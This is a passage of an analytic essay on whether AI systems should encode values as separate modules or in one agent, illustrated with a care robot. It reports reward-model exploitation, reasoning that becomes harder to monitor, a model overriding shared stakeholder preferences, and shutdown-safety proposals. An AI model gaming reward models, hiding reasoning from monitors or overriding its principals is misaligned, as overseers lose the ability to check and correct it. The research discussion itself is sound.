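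Values affect one another, and a single agent can learn how. In the care robot, Autonomy gives silence (R) a 10 because R respects the patient's refusal. But a refusal deserves that respect only if the patient understood the choice, and that depends partly on whether the robot was honest about what the medicine does. If the robot left out something important, R should score much lower for Autonomy. A weighted sum can't make this correction, because it adds Autonomy's score the same way no matter what the robot left out. The Autonomy module could make it, but only by learning a lot about honesty. If every module has to learn everything that affects its value, the designer ends up with three agents, each almost as complex as a single agent that handles all the values.

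A single agent also usually takes less compute. Three language models must each read every case, and more than once if they discuss it. The designer of a single agent doesn't have to choose an aggregation rule either, and every known rule violates some reasonable condition.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidance for models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One model is meant to learn all five so that it can use good judgement in situations its instructions don't address. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution, a document on how its Claude models should act and why. Anthropic generally favours judgement over rigid rules but sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons.

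Neither company leaves everything to judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A chain of command determines which instructions take priority when they conflict. The boundaries act as vetoes and the chain of command as a priority order, although the model has to learn them because no separate program enforces them. The model still has to judge how to trade the values off within the boundaries.

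In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the spec's guidance is thinnest for difficult cases. He considers the previous version solid and the new one similar, but objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in such cases. A care robot trained only on patients who wanted their medicine would have the same problem. Its Health and Autonomy modules would always recommend the same action, so the robot would learn nothing about how to choose between them.

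### Does training in values carry over to new cases?

A single agent has to apply its values in situations that nobody trained it on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic tried several ways of teaching older Claude models to do this and tested them on fictional dilemmas designed to elicit misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

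Training on reasons worked better. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably improved the models' behaviour, although neither closely resembled the test. When a model learned to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to teach the principles themselves. Models read documents about a specification before the usual training on good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training ended up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. Examples alone evidently don't determine which values a model learns. A care robot trained on examples of telling the family whenever a patient refuses a heart drug could learn that serious health risks justify overriding a patient, or that families have a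 right to know.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which compared training methods, because even the best of several methods can leave large gaps. But those results came from older models and a few tests, so Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to what developers can currently rely on.

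Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured the gaps from the models' behavior. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it because of the cost. Both choices were defensible, so the researchers didn't grade the choice. They varied the wording in five ways that kept every morally relevant fact, raised the stakes over five levels, and ran each combination 100 times.

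Wording alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points on at least one job. A model's consistency also varied between jobs. On an overall consistency scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for a decision about a chemical spill and 0.21 for one about a bank's data policy.

Libert and colleagues also included cases in which everyone affected preferred the same option and the relevant authorities permitted it. In the banking job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the other option in about 28% of these cases, which violates the Pareto condition. In one case, it favored transparency so strongly that it chose to give a customer details from internal documents, even though the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

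A weighted sum with fixed positive weights would never do this if each module scored the options correctly. It also keeps the same weights in situations its designer didn't anticipate, so the trade-off doesn't have to generalise. The care robot would weight Autonomy at 0.45 however someone phrased the case. But modules that are language models would probably be as sensitive to wording as the nine models were, so their scores could change even if the weights didn't. These results therefore support putting the trade-off in a fixed rule more than they support dividing the values among separate models. The nine models are older than the best current ones, and three jobs are a small sample.

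### Four needs and one body

Dulberg and colleagues compared the two designs more directly, using reinforcement learning. They built a grid world with four resources, one concentrated near each corner, and a creature with a bodily need for each. The creature's internal level of each resource started far below its target and fell a little with every step, so staying beside one resource would satisfy one need while the other three got worse. The creature could see only the nine squares around it, and it had to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

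The single agent was one neural network, rewarded for bringing all four needs closer to their targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one per need, and added up their Q-values, as in Q-decomposition. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor for the single agent and used the same value for the modular agent, so this setting gave the modular agent no advantage.

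The modular agent did better in three ways:

- **Exploration.** Learning agents usually begin with many random moves so that they discover what is available. The single agent improved as this period grew longer. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single agents with almost no random moves.
- **Speed.** It brought its needs to a stable level sooner, while the single agent first overshot the targets.
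- **Robustness.** Halfway through, the researchers fixed one need at 20, far above its target of 5. The single agent lost control of the other three needs and didn't clearly recover. The modular agent kept them in balance.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's influence on behaviour helps the others explore. When the creature is thirsty, the thirst module has the most influence and leads it towards water. The hunger module then learns about a part of the map it would not have led the creature to. Once the creature has drunk enough, the thirst module has less influence and another module takes over. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from other possible causes.

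The two agents also had different goals, which complicates the comparison. Each agent's reward was the fall in its *drive*, a measure of unmet need:

$$D_{\text{single}} = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^{\,4}} \qquad\qquad D_i = d_i^{\,2}$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance of need *i* from its target, *D*<sub>single</sub> is the single agent's drive, and *D<sub>i</sub>* is the drive of module *i*. Suppose one need is 4 units from its target and another is 2. For the single agent, a small improvement in the first need is worth eight times as much as the same improvement in the second, but for the modules together it is worth only twice as much.

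The difference matters most in the test of robustness. When the other needs are satisfied, moving a need from 1 unit off its target to exactly on target earns either agent 1 point. With the fourth need stuck 15 units above its target, the same improvement lowers the single agent's drive only from 225.002 to 225, earning it about 0.002 points, while the relevant module still earns 1. If the stuck need stayed in the single agent's formula, the disturbance removed nearly all of its incentive to look after the other needs. Some of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from scoring each need separately, and a designer could also give a single network a reward that adds up those separate scores.

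The task also didn't test the single agent's main theoretical advantage, which is handling needs that interact, because each need depended only on its own resource. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes bodies in which needs do interact. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its target but helps the immune system recover. An agent with one combined drive can learn to accept the fever because doing so reduces the total deviation over time. Summed modules could learn this too if they all had the relevant information and predicted what they would actually do together. But the modules in this task used Q-learning, so the illusion of control could make them misjudge such a plan.

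The team's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs increased. It attributes this to the modular agents' built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the task. A single agent's problem quickly gets harder as needs are added, because it has to learn about combinations of needs. This is the most encouraging result for designers who want to add values, though satisfying hunger and thirst in a simulation is very different from choosing between health and autonomy.

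#### Other comparisons

The best-known success of separate modules dates from 2017, when Harm van Seijen and colleagues used their *Hybrid Reward Architecture* to score 999,990 points, the highest possible, in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The system learned separate values for objects such as pellets and ghosts and combined them to choose a move. The researchers helped it considerably by supplying the locations of the objects instead of making it learn from the screen. For the record score, the system also stored successful sequences of moves and replayed them when the same level came up again. The result shows that dividing a reward can make a hard task learnable, but not how much of the score came from the division.

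*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) compared modular agents with "holistic" ones on navigation tasks. The modular agents learned faster how much to trust their observations over their predictions. The holistic agents needed ten times the usual training to learn this, and still did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The modules handled parts of a navigation problem, not different values. They helped because the division suited the task, so the study gives no reason to expect that separate modules for health, autonomy and honesty would also help.

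### When several evaluators are better than one

A committee can also reduce mistakes, but only if its members are answering the same question. Suppose the care robot has to determine whether the patient understood what the medicine does, and each evaluator has a 70% chance of being right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that a majority of *n* evaluators is right, for odd *n*, is

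$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *p* is each evaluator's chance of being right. This assumes that their errors are independent. Now suppose instead that in half of all cases, something in the situation leads all the evaluators to the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge independently in the other half.

| Evaluators | Independent errors | Errors shared in half of cases |
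|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 85% |

Extra evaluators can't raise accuracy above 85% in the second column, because a majority vote can't correct an error that they all make. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five independent evaluators is right only 32% of the time.

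Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of *n* equally accurate evaluators have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.6, five evaluators are worth about 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

Developers have tried this approach with *reward models*, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. A language model trained to score highly on one reward model tends to exploit its mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues used several reward models and were cautious when the scores disagreed, for instance by counting only the lowest. This greatly reduced the problem in their tests. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better if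 their members had differed since the earliest stage of training. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate the exploitation, because their members made similar mistakes and a language model could exploit any that they all shared.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Most of the debating systems in Motger and colleagues' review use copies of a single model, which would presumably share even more errors.

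All this supports using several evaluators within a module, but not giving each value its own module. A designer could ask five evaluators how much the medicine would help the patient and use their average as the Health module's score. That would make the score more accurate, but it wouldn't help the designer decide how to weigh health against autonomy. A single agent could use the same five evaluators, so the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on having separate modules.

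### Would the modules gain by merging?

Some theorists argue that a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single agent. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had earlier defended committees by pointing out that a group can't fall into a money pump if every member must agree to each change. When the members disagree, the group keeps what it has. Its choices then don't fit any single scale of value, yet it doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

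Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdrew this defence. The objection came from a conversation that *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells. Their example has two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

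John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they start with mushroom and can only get to pepperoni through anchovy, they stay with mushroom. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Giving up vetoes benefits both friends only on the right terms, however. Suppose that on 10% of evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 20% they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both friends give up their vetoes, David gains 2 points on 10% of evenings and loses 1 point on 20%, so he gains nothing on average. If he gives up his veto only half the time, at random, they have anchovy as often as before, mushroom on 10% fewer evenings and pepperoni on 10% more. Each friend then gains 0.1 points per evening on average.

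Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group can keep making such agreements until its choices fit a single scale of value, and that it then behaves like one agent that maximises a total. They present this as an informal argument and name several weak points. The members must plan ahead when they sign the agreement, although in the example they consider only the next trade once trading starts. They also need the same beliefs about which offers will come up, because otherwise they may prefer to bet against each other, like Critch and Russell's cake owners.

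A committee that plans ahead may not need the agreement. If John knows that switching to anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, and that David will accept it, he can allow the switch and still use his veto in other cases. This works only if the members can foresee the later offers.

The argument is a good reason not to let every module in the care robot veto every change of plan. With those vetoes, the robot would stick with whatever it was already doing, and could miss a sequence of changes that all three modules would score as an improvement. But the argument doesn't count against using modules, because "one agent" here describes how the group behaves, not how an engineer builds it. A robot that adds its modules' scores with fixed weights already maximises a single total, so merging them would bring no further gain.

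Some designers may also want to keep the gaps in an agent's preferences that such agreements would close. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using these gaps to build agents that people can safely shut down. An agent with no preference between being shut down and staying on has less reason to interfere with the off switch. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any such proposal has to get around their argument.

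### Are modules easier to audit?

People who favour modules often say that outsiders can check them more easily. This is partly true of a weighted sum, because an auditor can look up how much each module contributed to a decision. A single agent can explain itself in words but may leave out what drove the decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A module's score can't be a mere rationalisation, because the aggregator uses it to make the decision.

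A module's score may not measure what its label suggests. Suppose developers trained the Health module on nurses' ratings, and the nurses gave low ratings to treatments that upset patients. Health's scores would then partly reflect autonomy. The robot would count autonomy twice, and its log would record some of that influence as a health reason. If the module is a large neural network, nobody can discover this by reading its weights.

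An auditor can test for it by changing one fact at a time. If the patient's wishes change but the medical facts don't, Health's scores should stay the same. The auditor could also reword a case, as Libert and colleagues did, and check which module's scores move. Separate scores help the auditor find where a fault lies. The same tests work on a single agent, but they reveal only changes in its final decision, which may stay the same until several small shifts add up.

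Separate modules are less helpful for finding a fault that comes from how the modules interact. In Laroche and colleagues' maze, every module could correctly work out its own best route while the agent as a whole stood still. Checking each module separately would have missed this problem. An arbiter can also have faults that are hard to find, because a record of which module it followed doesn't explain why it chose that module. When language-model agents discuss a case first, an auditor also has to explain why their scores changed during the discussion.

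In a modular system, it is easier to fix one value without changing the others. An engineer can retrain the Health module and leave the other modules' parameters untouched, whereas retraining a single agent to give more weight to health may also change how honest it is. But if the modules share most of one network and differ only in their output layers, as in Shen and colleagues' system, retraining the shared part can change all of them.

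### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the comparisons so far gives modular and single agents the same moral task, the same information and the same goal. A fair test would build four systems from one language model, with the same total training and running costs:

| System | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One large agent | The weighted sum of all the values' scores | Represents the single-agent view with an explicit trade-off |
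| Several smaller modules | One value each, added with the same weights | Tests the effect of separating the values |
| Several smaller copies | The weighted sum for every copy, with their outputs averaged | Shows how much comes from averaging alone |
| One large agent | Documents that explain the values and how they interact | Represents the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic |

The first two systems have the same goal, which avoids the main weakness of the homeostasis experiment. If the modules did better than the large agent but no better than the averaged copies, the benefit would come from combining several outputs, not from dividing the values among modules.

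The researchers would then present all four systems with unfamiliar cases, including reworded versions and cases with options that are worse on every value. To test the strongest argument for a single agent, some cases should make one value depend on another, as when a patient has refused a medicine because of false information. Others should suddenly raise the stakes for one value, to see whether the system neglects the rest. Finally, the researchers could plant a fault in each system, such as a tendency to exaggerate side effects, and time how long independent auditors take to find and repair it.

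People who had no part in the training would have to judge the decisions. Otherwise, the test would favour a system trained on the judges' own scores. The most useful cases would be those on which nearly all the judges agreed. If they disagreed about how much autonomy to give up for better health, a system could do better just because its trade-off matched the majority's.
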